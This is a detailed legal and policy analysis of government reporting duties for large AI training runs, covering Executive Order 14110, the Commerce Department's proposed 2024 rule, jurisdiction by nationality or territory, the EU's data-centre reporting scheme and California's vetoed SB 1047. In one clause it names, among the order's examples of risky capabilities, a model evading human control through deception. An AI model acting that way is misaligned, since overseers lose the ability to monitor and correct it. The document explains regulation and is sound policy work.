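# Reporting duties for large AI training runs: tied to the developer's nationality or to the location of the compute

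## What is a reporting duty for a training run, and what can it be tied to?

A reporting duty for AI training runs is a legal obligation to tell a government about the training of a very large AI model, or about the computers that could train one. A training run is the process by which a model learns from data. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The best-known reporting duty came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the US government of runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

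A reporting duty needs some tie between the state and the training run. A nationality-based duty binds a person or company because of citizenship, place of incorporation or headquarters, wherever it acts. A territory-based duty binds anyone, of any nationality, who trains a model or runs a computing cluster (a set of machines networked closely enough to train one model together) inside the country. If a US company trained a model in Virginia, an American duty of either kind would apply. Only the nationality-based duty would apply if that company trained on computers rented abroad, and only the territory-based duty would apply if a foreign company trained in Virginia.

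### Why governments count operations

Regulators need a test that separates the few very large training runs from the many ordinary ones and that can be applied before the model exists. The US and the EU both chose training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take some 20,000 A100s about half a year.

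A developer can also estimate the figure from the model's design. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data, the result is just over 10^26.

Data centers have grown considerably since the order. The largest one known to the research institute Epoch AI is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and was built by Amazon for the AI developer Anthropic. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. At its theoretical peak, it would perform 10^26 operations in under two days, though real runs fall well short of peak speed. Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

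Heim and Koessler prefer training compute as a measure because it is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. They also argue that it rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms, and that it correlates with capability. Across many experiments, models trained with more compute have made smaller prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities.

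Training compute is only loosely correlated with a model's ability, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 broke the pattern of each GPT model using about a hundred times more compute than the last. Josh You of Epoch AI told the outlet he believed OpenAI had judged its large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter, with safeguards based on tests of the model itself.

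It is also hard to decide which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run and leave out later fine-tuning, which they estimated in 2024 usually took around 1% of the main run's compute. That advice is now dated because developers have come to use far more compute on reinforcement learning after the main run. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts everything done before release to improve the model. The Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. Both thresholds become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so frontier runs become ten times larger in roughly a year and a half. It concludes that regulators will have to raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of qualifying models.

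### How a report differs from a license or an inspection

Reporting is the mildest requirement a government can attach to a compute threshold. Under a pure reporting duty, a developer files its report and can proceed with the run. Under a licensing rule it would have to wait for permission, and under an inspection regime officials would check the run themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, separates strict thresholds, above which a run would be forbidden, from regulated ones, above which it would need a license or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals give figures. These four set their strict thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and three of them also set a lower, regulated threshold between 10^22 and 10^25.

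A reporting duty still gives a government information it would otherwise lack. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to guess. When Epoch AI tried to list every model above 10^25 operations, it searched public leaderboards for models that scored as well as ones already known to exceed that threshold. That method works only after a model is released, whereas a developer can report a training run while still planning it.

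The weakness of a reporting duty is that the government has to take the developer's word. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate, to confirm that a developer has disclosed every run, or to detect that a developer has split its training across reporting boundaries to stay under the reporting threshold.

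A duty can also be tied to the computing hardware. Executive Order 14110 had a second threshold for clusters that were connected by fast internal networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed. Under such a duty, the government learns of the capacity for a large run, whatever the owner plans to do with it, but doesn't learn of any run spread over smaller clusters.

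### Who takes part in a run, and what each of them knows

At New Carlisle, one company trains models on another's computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats who owns AI chips and who uses them as separate questions, and a rule-maker has to do the same. Up to five parties may be involved in one training run, and they don't all have the same information about it.

The developer knows nearly everything about the run, including the design, the data, the planned number of operations, the test results and how it guards the finished model. If the developer belongs to a group, its parent company approves the budget and can usually demand the rest of this information. A rule addressed to the parent covers its branches, which are legally part of the same company, but does not automatically bind its subsidiaries, which are separate companies that it owns.

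The cloud operator runs the data center and rents out its computing power. It knows who the customer is, how many chips the customer has and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours of rental gives an upper limit on the size of the run. The developer can measure how far the true figure falls below that limit, but the operator may only be able to estimate it. The operator may also not know whether the customer is training a new model or serving an old one to users.

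The data center operator often owns the chips too, but it may lease them from a separate owner, who may know little more than where the chips are and who is paying for them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call large-scale training detectable because it takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. A host government that grants the building permit and the grid connection will almost certainly know about the site, but it cannot learn from a power bill whose model is training there.

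### The possible ties and the law behind them

A state can tie a reporting duty for a training run to the developer's nationality, the location of the computers, the cloud operator's nationality, the origin of the chips, or the market where the developer sells the finished model. Customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, determines whether a state may use each of these ties to regulate conduct abroad. American lawyers usually consult the American Law Institute's summary of that law, the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States*. The Restatement is influential but is not itself law, because the Institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars.

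Under the permissive basic test for jurisdiction, a state may regulate where it has a "genuine connection" to the subject of the rule (quoted in Ryngaert 2021, *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*). A few recognized principles supply that connection in most cases.

Territory is the simplest basis for a reporting duty. A state may make law for persons, property and conduct within its borders, so it can require anyone who trains a model there, including a foreign company, to report the training run.

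Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate what its own people and companies do abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* gives the example of the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids US citizens and residents, companies organized under US law, and companies with their principal place of business in the United States from bribing foreign officials. The drafter of a reporting duty can therefore choose whether a company counts as American because of where it is organized, where it has its principal place of business, or either. The same principle supports a duty on the cloud operator. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe operators as "jurisdictional hooks" through which a government can reach data centers abroad that are run by domestic companies.

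The effects principle allows a state to regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect inside its territory. The standard example is competition law, under which companies that fix prices abroad can be liable where their customers pay. A duty tied to the market rests on this principle, or directly on territory if the rule applies to the sale. Such a duty can miss a model that the developer keeps for its own use, since that model may never reach the market.

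The origin of the chips is a less clear basis for a reporting duty. A state can set conditions when chips leave its territory, which is ordinary territorial regulation. It is harder to say whether a chip's origin still gives that state a genuine connection to what a foreign company does with it years later in a third country. Ryngaert criticizes the Restatement for leaving "genuine connection" undefined and doubts that every territorial link is strong enough. His example is a payment between foreigners whose only link to the United States is that it clears in dollars through an American bank. A duty that followed the chips through several resales would be open to the same objection.

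Another basis for jurisdiction, the protective principle, covers foreign conduct directed against a state's security, with espionage and counterfeiting as the classic cases. It seems a poor fit for a commercial training run, which is not directed against anyone.

Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, disputes that the law is this permissive. He argues that a state violates other peoples' right to self-determination when it imposes rules on them that they have not accepted. He makes an exception for laws that a state applies to its own nationals abroad, provided they keep their political rights at home. If he is right, a duty based on nationality is easier to justify than one imposed on foreign developers because of the effects their conduct has in the regulating state. He acknowledges that his is a minority position, but host countries are likely to make the same complaint.

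In the United States, domestic law limits a duty to report training runs abroad more tightly than international law does. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only at home unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. If it has not, the Transnational Litigation Blog explains, a court identifies the "focus" of the provision and, since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. International law may therefore permit a duty to report runs abroad that the statute does not authorize.

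### Making a rule and enforcing it

The Restatement distinguishes the authority to make law from the authority to enforce it. (A third kind, the authority of courts to apply law, matters less here.) A state can make law for people abroad on any of the grounds above, but as a rule it can enforce that law only within its own borders. The classic source is *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927 after a French steamer sank a Turkish ship on the high seas. Turkey tried the French officer when he came ashore in Istanbul, and the court found no breach of international law. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but may judge acts committed elsewhere in its own courts.

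A developer's home state can order it to report a training run abroad and can fine it at home if it does not, but the state cannot send inspectors to the data center unless the host country agrees. Richardson and colleagues argue more generally that claiming jurisdiction does not give a state control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

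A demand for information is harder to classify, because a company can often answer it from its home country. Shurson (2025), in *Investigative Jurisdiction*, follows the dominant view that an order to produce data is already an act of enforcement, since it is backed by a penalty. Under the traditional rule, a state would then need the other state's consent to obtain data from abroad in this way. States increasingly issue such orders without consent. Belgian courts, for instance, have ordered an American service provider to hand over data or pay a penalty. Shurson would allow such orders in criminal investigations, within limits meant to respect the other state's interests. A periodic report to a regulator differs from a police order, but a government that doubted a report and demanded the underlying logs from a foreign data center would face the same dispute.

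Suppose a company incorporated in Delaware trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in a rented data center in Malaysia, and each country has a reporting duty with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The US duty applies to US companies wherever they train, and the Malaysian duty applies to anyone who trains in Malaysia. Both countries have a valid basis for jurisdiction, the US through nationality and Malaysia through territory, and customary international law has no rule for ranking them. The Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law (1987) required states to weigh their interests against each other's. The Restatement (Fourth) dropped that requirement because its drafters found too little state practice to support it.

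If the two governments' requirements are compatible, the company files two reports. But if Malaysia forbids the company to send details of the site abroad, Washington could fine it for not reporting, and Malaysia could punish it or shut down the data center if it did report.

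## What did the American nationality-based rule require, and whom did it cover?

President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed a reporting duty on "companies" developing large models, without mentioning where they were based. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed limiting the duty by nationality in a rule to carry out the order. The rule covered American citizens and companies wherever they trained, along with individuals of any nationality who were in the United States. It never took effect, but it set out in detail how a nationality-based duty could work.

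### The order of October 2023

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of large models and from holders of large computing clusters.

The developers' duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

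These companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated threats. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the finished model's parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

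The cluster duty was broader still, covering "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to set and regularly update the technical thresholds for both duties, and it supplied interim thresholds. Under these, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster was covered if it was in a single data center, had internal networking above 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

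Neither subsection limits who must report by nationality or place. The drafters could have written such a limit, since the next subsection, on cloud providers, distinguishes American providers from foreign customers. Read literally, section 4.2(a) would have required a French company to report to the US government on a model it trained in France.

The order could not reach that far by itself, because it was an instruction to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer would owe a report only once the Commerce Department demanded one, so the duty's coverage depended on whom the department chose to ask. The order named the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on the industrial base for national defense, as the source of the department's power to demand reports.

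### From a survey to a proposed rule

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, handled the task. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it issued a mandatory survey to companies identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. BIS described the survey in its notice of the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11.

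The proposed rule would have required developers who met its conditions to report on their own initiative every quarter for as long as they met them, whereas a survey goes to companies the government already knows about. BIS planned to add the rule as section 702.7 of its industrial survey regulations and invited comments until October 11. Companies that had completed the January survey would have had to report only changes since then.

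The order had referred to companies and other entities in general, but BIS's proposed rule would impose the reporting duty only on "covered U.S. persons".

### Who was a covered U.S. person?

The definition has four parts, and a developer that fits any one of them is covered.

The rule would have covered US citizens wherever they were, so an American who trained a sufficiently large model in London would have had to report it, as would one in Virginia. Few individuals, though, could pay for a run above 10^26 operations. It's less clear how the rule would have applied to an American engineer employed by a foreign developer. The duty falls on a covered person who "engages in" a training run, and BIS did not explain whether that includes employees or only their employer.

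The definition also includes lawful permanent residents, who are foreign nationals with the right to live in the United States indefinitely. The rule covers them because of their legal status, which, like citizenship, they keep when they travel.

The most important part of the definition covers any entity "organized under the laws of the United States" or of a jurisdiction within it, "including foreign branches". The test is where a company was legally formed. The rule therefore covers a Delaware company whose owners, staff and computers are all abroad, but not a Cayman Islands company with headquarters in San Francisco. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act would cover both. The words about branches confirm that a Delaware company can't avoid reporting by training through its Singapore office. However, the definition doesn't cover a subsidiary formed under Singapore law, so a developer could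 avoid reporting by training through one.

Finally, the definition covers "any person (individual) located in the United States". This part is territorial, so it applies to a Canadian researcher living in Boston and would stop applying if she moved back to Toronto.

The proposed rule is therefore a hybrid, but its territorial part is very small because the word "individual" limits it to human beings. The similar definition of a U.S. person in BIS's export control regulations ends with "any person in the United States", which includes foreign companies operating there. Under the AI rule, a French company that trained a model on rented computers in Virginia would not be a covered U.S. person unless it did so through an American subsidiary.

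| Who trains, and where | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Delaware company, in Virginia or Malaysia | Yes | Organized under US law |
| The Delaware company's branch in Singapore | Yes | Part of the same legal company |
| The Delaware company's Singapore subsidiary, in Singapore | No | Separate company organized under foreign law |
| A Japanese company's Delaware subsidiary, in Japan | Yes | Organized under US law |
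| A French company, on rented computers in Virginia | No | Foreign entity; the location test applies only to individuals |
| A US citizen acting alone, in London | Yes | Citizenship |
| A Canadian citizen acting alone, in Boston | Yes | Individual located in the United States |

The oddest result is that the rule excluded a French company training in Virginia, since a reporting duty is easiest to justify and enforce within a country's own territory. The order's wording was broad enough to include foreign companies training in the United States, but BIS left them out without giving a reason.

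### What triggered a report

A covered U.S. person had to notify BIS if it engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned to within six months. The applicable activities were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above a set size.

The training threshold depended only on the amount of computation. BIS repeated the order's long definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the notification requirement applied to "any AI model training run" above the limit, so a developer could not avoid it by arguing that its model was harmless. Models trained mainly on biological data, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, were to be surveyed separately.

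Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and BIS counted each such step as two operations. The common rule of thumb for estimating training compute uses the same convention. A developer that counted each step as one operation would report half the true figure, so a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations would appear to fall below the threshold.

A subtler change could have had a similar effect. The order's interim threshold of 10^26 operations applied to all the training behind a *model*, whereas the proposed rule applied the same threshold to a training *run*. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations on the main run and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning afterwards, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold. It would exceed the proposed rule's threshold only if the two stages counted as one run. BIS defined a training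 run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data" and expressly included fine-tuning, but it did not say whether to add the stages together. The growth of reinforcement learning has made this question more important.

For clusters, BIS kept the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second. At the 16-bit precision common in training, that takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The New Carlisle data center would reach about seven times that figure if one fast network joined all its machines. BIS's calculation excluded speed gains from "sparsity", a feature that lets chips skip some multiplications by zero. Chipmakers often advertise a speed twice as high with sparsity switched on.

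BIS narrowed the order's description of a cluster by raising the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, but widened it by dropping the requirement that all the machines be in a single data center. The machines only had to be "transitively connected", meaning that A and C belong to the same cluster if each has a fast link to B. A developer that joined several neighboring buildings with a fast enough network could therefore have had one reportable cluster instead of the several smaller ones it would have had under the order's interim test.

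The cluster duty applied to the same covered U.S. persons, wherever the cluster was located. A Delaware company that bought a large cluster in Malaysia would have had to notify BIS, but a foreign company that bought one in Texas in its own name would not.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds in September 2024. The number could have been zero because, according to BIS, all or virtually all existing models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS expected the number of covered developers to rise, although the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds to limit the increase. At least one developer, xAI, has since comfortably exceeded the training threshold with Grok 4.

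### What a developer would have had to file

Notices were due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each covered the company's plans for the next six months. A covered company that decided in March to start a large run on September 1 would include it in the April 15 notice, which covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit. It would have seven days to answer any clarifying questions, though it could ask for more time.

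The rule did not require the company to wait for BIS at any point, and BIS set itself no deadline for sending its questions. So in principle, the run could begin before the government knew much more than that it was planned.

The schedule worked best for runs that companies planned well in advance. If a company decided on April 20 to begin a run in May, its next notice would not be due until July 15, when the run might already be over. BIS's explanation of the rule required companies to report activities from the quarter just ended as well as future plans, but the regulation's description of a notice mentioned only activities planned for the next six months. A final rule would have needed to resolve the difference.

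After notifying BIS once, a company would also have had to send a statement in each later quarter when it had nothing to report, affirming that this was the case. It could have stopped after seven consecutive quarters, or nearly two years. This would have made it harder for a developer to escape BIS's notice after a single run. But a developer that had never notified BIS would not have had to file anything while it stayed below the thresholds, so BIS could not have told from its silence whether it had no large run or had hidden one.

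BIS's questions had to cover four topics, which it took almost word for word from the order and its own summary of it:

- training activities, present and planned, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them;
- ownership and possession of the model weights, and the measures protecting those;
- red-team results and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives;
- any other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

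The last topic would have let BIS ask about nearly anything relevant to a model's dangers, and the rule stated that the questions "may not be limited to" the list. But the list did not expressly include the country where a training run took place, which is the item that matters most for a duty that follows developers abroad. The order had required cluster owners to report the location and total power of their machines, but BIS's four topics were all about models. BIS could have asked where a run was happening, and probably would have, but the proposed text did not guarantee that it would ask.

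BIS estimated that the companies would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year answering its questions. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, which is little compared with the work of training a frontier model. BIS acknowledged that the answers would be extremely sensitive and asked for comments on how to collect and store them. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense.

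The proposed section set no penalties of its own and relied on those in the Act. Under the Act, willfully failing to comply with a demand for information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be small for a company that could afford such a run. Any deterrent would have come mostly from the threat of prosecution and the prospect of a dispute with a government that is also a customer and a regulator. Because the offense must be willful, an honest miscalculation of the number of operations would not have been a crime.

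### The power behind the rule

BIS based the rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President obtain information he considers necessary or appropriate for administering the Act from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He may require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The section expressly covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated the President's power under this section to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

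The section therefore authorizes more than BIS proposed to do. If the government doubted a company's report, it could use the section to inspect records and premises, at least in the United States.

The main legal objection to the rule was that it used a law about defense supplies to regulate AI safety. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more generally that presidents of both parties have turned a tool for wartime mobilization into one for general economic intervention, under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. He is concerned with subsidies to favored industries, but a critic of the AI rule can make a similar argument: whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon is a question of public safety and has little to do with whether the Pentagon can buy enough of what it needs.

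BIS's own account of its usual surveys partly supports this objection. Most ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, with at most "a few non-standard questions". Almost all of the AI rule's questions were non-standard. The rule would also have imposed a continuing duty that covered future plans, whereas an industrial study normally describes a sector at a particular time.

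In its notice, BIS justified each set of questions on defense grounds. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know how many American companies were building such models and whether it should stimulate more development. It needed safety tests because an unreliable model could cause deaths in a weapon or vehicle, and cybersecurity details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on. BIS said it needed to know about dangerous capabilities because adversaries and terrorists might use these models too, and the defense industry had to prepare for that.

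The wording of the Act helps BIS's case. It defines national defense to include homeland security and "any directly related activity", and it gives the President discretion over what information he needs. Congress has repeatedly amended the Act, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, some of these amendments broadened the definition of national defense and therefore the purposes for which presidents may use the Act. BIS could also point out that the rule only asked for information and did not order any company to change a model or delay a release.

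On balance, the reply is strong for questions about how many models exist, who holds them, how reliable they are and how well their owners protect them, because a buyer of military equipment would want to know all of that. It is weaker for the open-ended fourth topic, and for tests of dangerous capabilities in models that no one plans to sell to the armed forces, where the connection to defense supply is less direct. The rule never reached a court. A court would have had to decide how far the Act extended, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

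Section 705 may also help explain why BIS chose a nationality-based duty. A power to study "the United States industrial base" fits an American developer well, even when its computers are abroad. It's a poor fit for a French company training in France, and American courts would probably not read "any person" as a clear enough sign that Congress meant to reach such a company. But the statute doesn't explain why BIS left out foreign companies training in the United States, since the data centers there are arguably part of the American industrial base.

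### What happened to the rule, and whether the power survives

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. BIS had not finalized the rule by then and never did, so the quarterly duty did not come into force. The mandatory survey of January 2024 was the only reporting that BIS imposed under section 4.2(a).

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705, and BIS still surveys defense industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. If section 705 is in force at the time, a future president could direct BIS to demand reports on AI training again without a new law from Congress.

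That condition matters because most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions exempt from the expiry date, including the one on reviews of foreign investment. Section 705 is not among them.

Congress has usually renewed the Act in time. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. One lasted from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other from October to November 2025. If the AI rule had been in force during the 2025 lapse, BIS would have lacked its main legal basis for demanding reports, possibly when the October 15 notices were due.

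Since then, Congress has extended the Act for short periods. It first moved the expiry date to January 30, 2026. It then used the annual defense bill to move the date to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The most recent extension, in a temporary funding law, moves the date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

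Section 705 is therefore in force as of December 5, 2026, but expires in six days. Government funding expires the same day, and Congress had not passed another temporary funding law as of November 30, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds expected one lasting until February or March. A new funding law would not automatically extend the Defense Production Act, because Congress made the September extension in a separate section. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a pending House bill that would extend the expiry date by five years, which would make a reporting duty based on section 705 much more secure.

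## What does a duty tied to the location of the compute require?

A duty tied to the location of the compute would cover a French company training a model on rented computers in Virginia, which the American rule would have missed. The state can put the duty on the developer, but the duty is easier to enforce against the facility's operator because the operator has buildings and staff in the country, and the developer may have neither.

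No country is known to have a reporting duty for AI training that is tied to the location of the compute. The EU's reporting rules for data centers and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 contain parts of such a scheme.

### From definition to inspection

The state must first define which facilities have to be reported. It can set the threshold by computing speed, as the proposed American rule did for clusters, or by electrical power, as the EU does. Power is easier to check because the grid company also measures it. But a site full of ordinary web servers can use as much power as an AI cluster, and newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity. Speed is a better guide to what a site could train, but officials have to know which chips are inside and how they are connected.

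The definition must also specify what counts as a single facility. EU rules require a separate report for each data center on a shared campus. If a developer linked three of these data centers into one cluster, the EU's database would show three medium-sized sites rather than one large one.

The operator of a reportable facility registers its owner, its location, the number and type of its chips, and the network that joins them. The operator then reports changes in capacity and any large jobs. A job is a continuous stretch of work that one customer runs on a given set of machines. The state could require a report whenever the maximum number of operations a job could perform, calculated from the number of chips and the rental time, exceeds 10^26.

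Sastry and colleagues list this kind of reporting among several ways for governments to learn more about AI development. Others include an international register of AI chips and methods for monitoring workloads while protecting customers' privacy. They warn that such measures could leak commercial and strategic secrets, and they suggest exempting small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI.

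Finally, officials can visit the site to count the chips, trace the network cables, read the electricity meters and compare the operator's logs with its reports.

### What the operator can see

An operator can report only what it knows, which depends on the kind of data center it runs. The EU's reporting rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), define three kinds.

| Kind of data center | What the operator can normally see | What it may not see |
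|---|---|---|
| Enterprise: a company runs the site for its own needs | Chips, power, network, jobs and, if it is the developer, the model | Little, if the whole run takes place there |
| Co-hosting: customers use the operator's servers, as in most cloud services | Chips, power, network, length of each job, paying customer | The model, its purpose, work done at other sites |
| Colocation: customers install and manage their own servers | Power, floor space, the tenant | The same things, plus the individual jobs and the tenant's own customers |

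A cloud operator can sometimes guess whether a customer is training a model or serving users. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, so power use and traffic between the machines stay high day and night. Demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls with the time of day. Reinforcement learning makes the guess harder because the model learns from large numbers of answers it generates, and generating them resembles serving users.

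Even a correct guess would reveal little about the model's data, abilities or test results. The operator could ask the customer, but the government would then be relying on the developer's word, passed on by the operator. An operator also cannot see the parts of a run that happen elsewhere. If a developer performed 6 × 10^25 operations in Malaysia and the same number in Norway on the same model, each operator would see a job below 10^26.

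Colocation, in which tenants keep their own servers in another company's building, adds a further problem. The tenant may be a cloud company that rents its servers to a developer, so a rule addressed to the building's operator would fall on the party that knows least about the training run. The EU lets colocation operators collect figures from their tenants through an anonymous internal system. That works for adding up energy use, but it would defeat a duty meant to identify who is training a model. A training rule would do better to bind whoever manages the servers and require the building's operator to name its tenants.

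### The EU's reporting scheme

The EU's reporting scheme for data centers is the nearest working example of a duty tied to the location of the compute. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make data centers on their territory disclose their energy performance, and a delegated regulation of 2024 lists what operators must send to a European database. The duty applies to sites whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, whatever the operator's nationality.

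For AI training, that threshold is very low. An Nvidia H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so a 500-kilowatt site could hold fewer than 400 of them. At 40% of their top speed, they would need about 20 years to perform 10^26 operations. The scheme therefore already covers practically every site in the EU that could host a run of that size, except data centers that serve only defense and civil protection.

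Operators report by May 15 each year on the previous calendar year. They give:

- the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date;
- its backup arrangements for power and cooling;
- its floor area and installed computing power demand;
- its consumption of energy and water, use of renewable energy and reuse of waste heat;
- its server and storage capacity;
- the volume of data entering and leaving the site.

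The regulation does not require operators to report AI training, name their customers or list individual jobs. The reports would also come late for tracking training runs. If a developer started a run in January 2026, the electricity it used could first appear in a report due in May 2027, as part of a total for the whole year.

The EU measures server capacity with a benchmark designed for conventional servers. The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data center operators, warned that results for conventional servers and for servers with AI chips are not comparable and should not be added together. An official could not convert the reported total into operations per second. Data traffic figures might help identify training runs, since a run can keep a site busy while exchanging little data with the outside world. The Commission's draft amendments of March 2026, *Annexes to the Delegated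 Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, would delete these figures. Some operators had found them hard to report, according to the accompanying draft regulation.

The scheme has also had trouble getting operators to report. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) cites EU figures showing that only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770 sites, had reported. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. In September 2026, the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* described continuing problems in the second round of reporting.

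Officials did not have a complete list of sites to check the returns against. In *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a study for the Commission, AIT, Borderstep and EY (2025) counted the data centers in each country mainly from Data Centre Map, an online directory, and acknowledged that the count might be incomplete. A register of AI clusters could also be incomplete, since it would contain only the operators that come forward. But the gap should be much smaller, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts and a government is unlikely to overlook a site of that size.

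The Commission and the host country can see each site's figures, but the public sees only national and EU totals. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the confidentiality clause, which the Commission adopted almost word for word. Their sources said the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published each site's figures. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules. Secrecy is less of a defect in a duty meant to inform the government, and the American rule would also have kept its reports confidential. But secrecy prevents researchers and journalists from noticing a missing site or a figure that looks wrong.

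Some of this is due to change under a rating scheme, with public labels for individual data centers, that the Commission put forward on September 21, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinize the scheme and that the first labels were expected in 2027. The labels rate how efficiently a data center uses energy and water. In the March draft they also showed a size category, but the highest category begins at 10 megawatts, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s would fall in the same category as one a tenth as large. Outside checks on the figures are further off. The law firm Linklaters, in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), described the July draft as leaving partial auditing for the Commission to consider in a review due by the end of 2028.

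### California's vetoed cluster duty

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, dealt more directly with training but was less like a register. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster by the same computing and networking speeds as Executive Order 14110.

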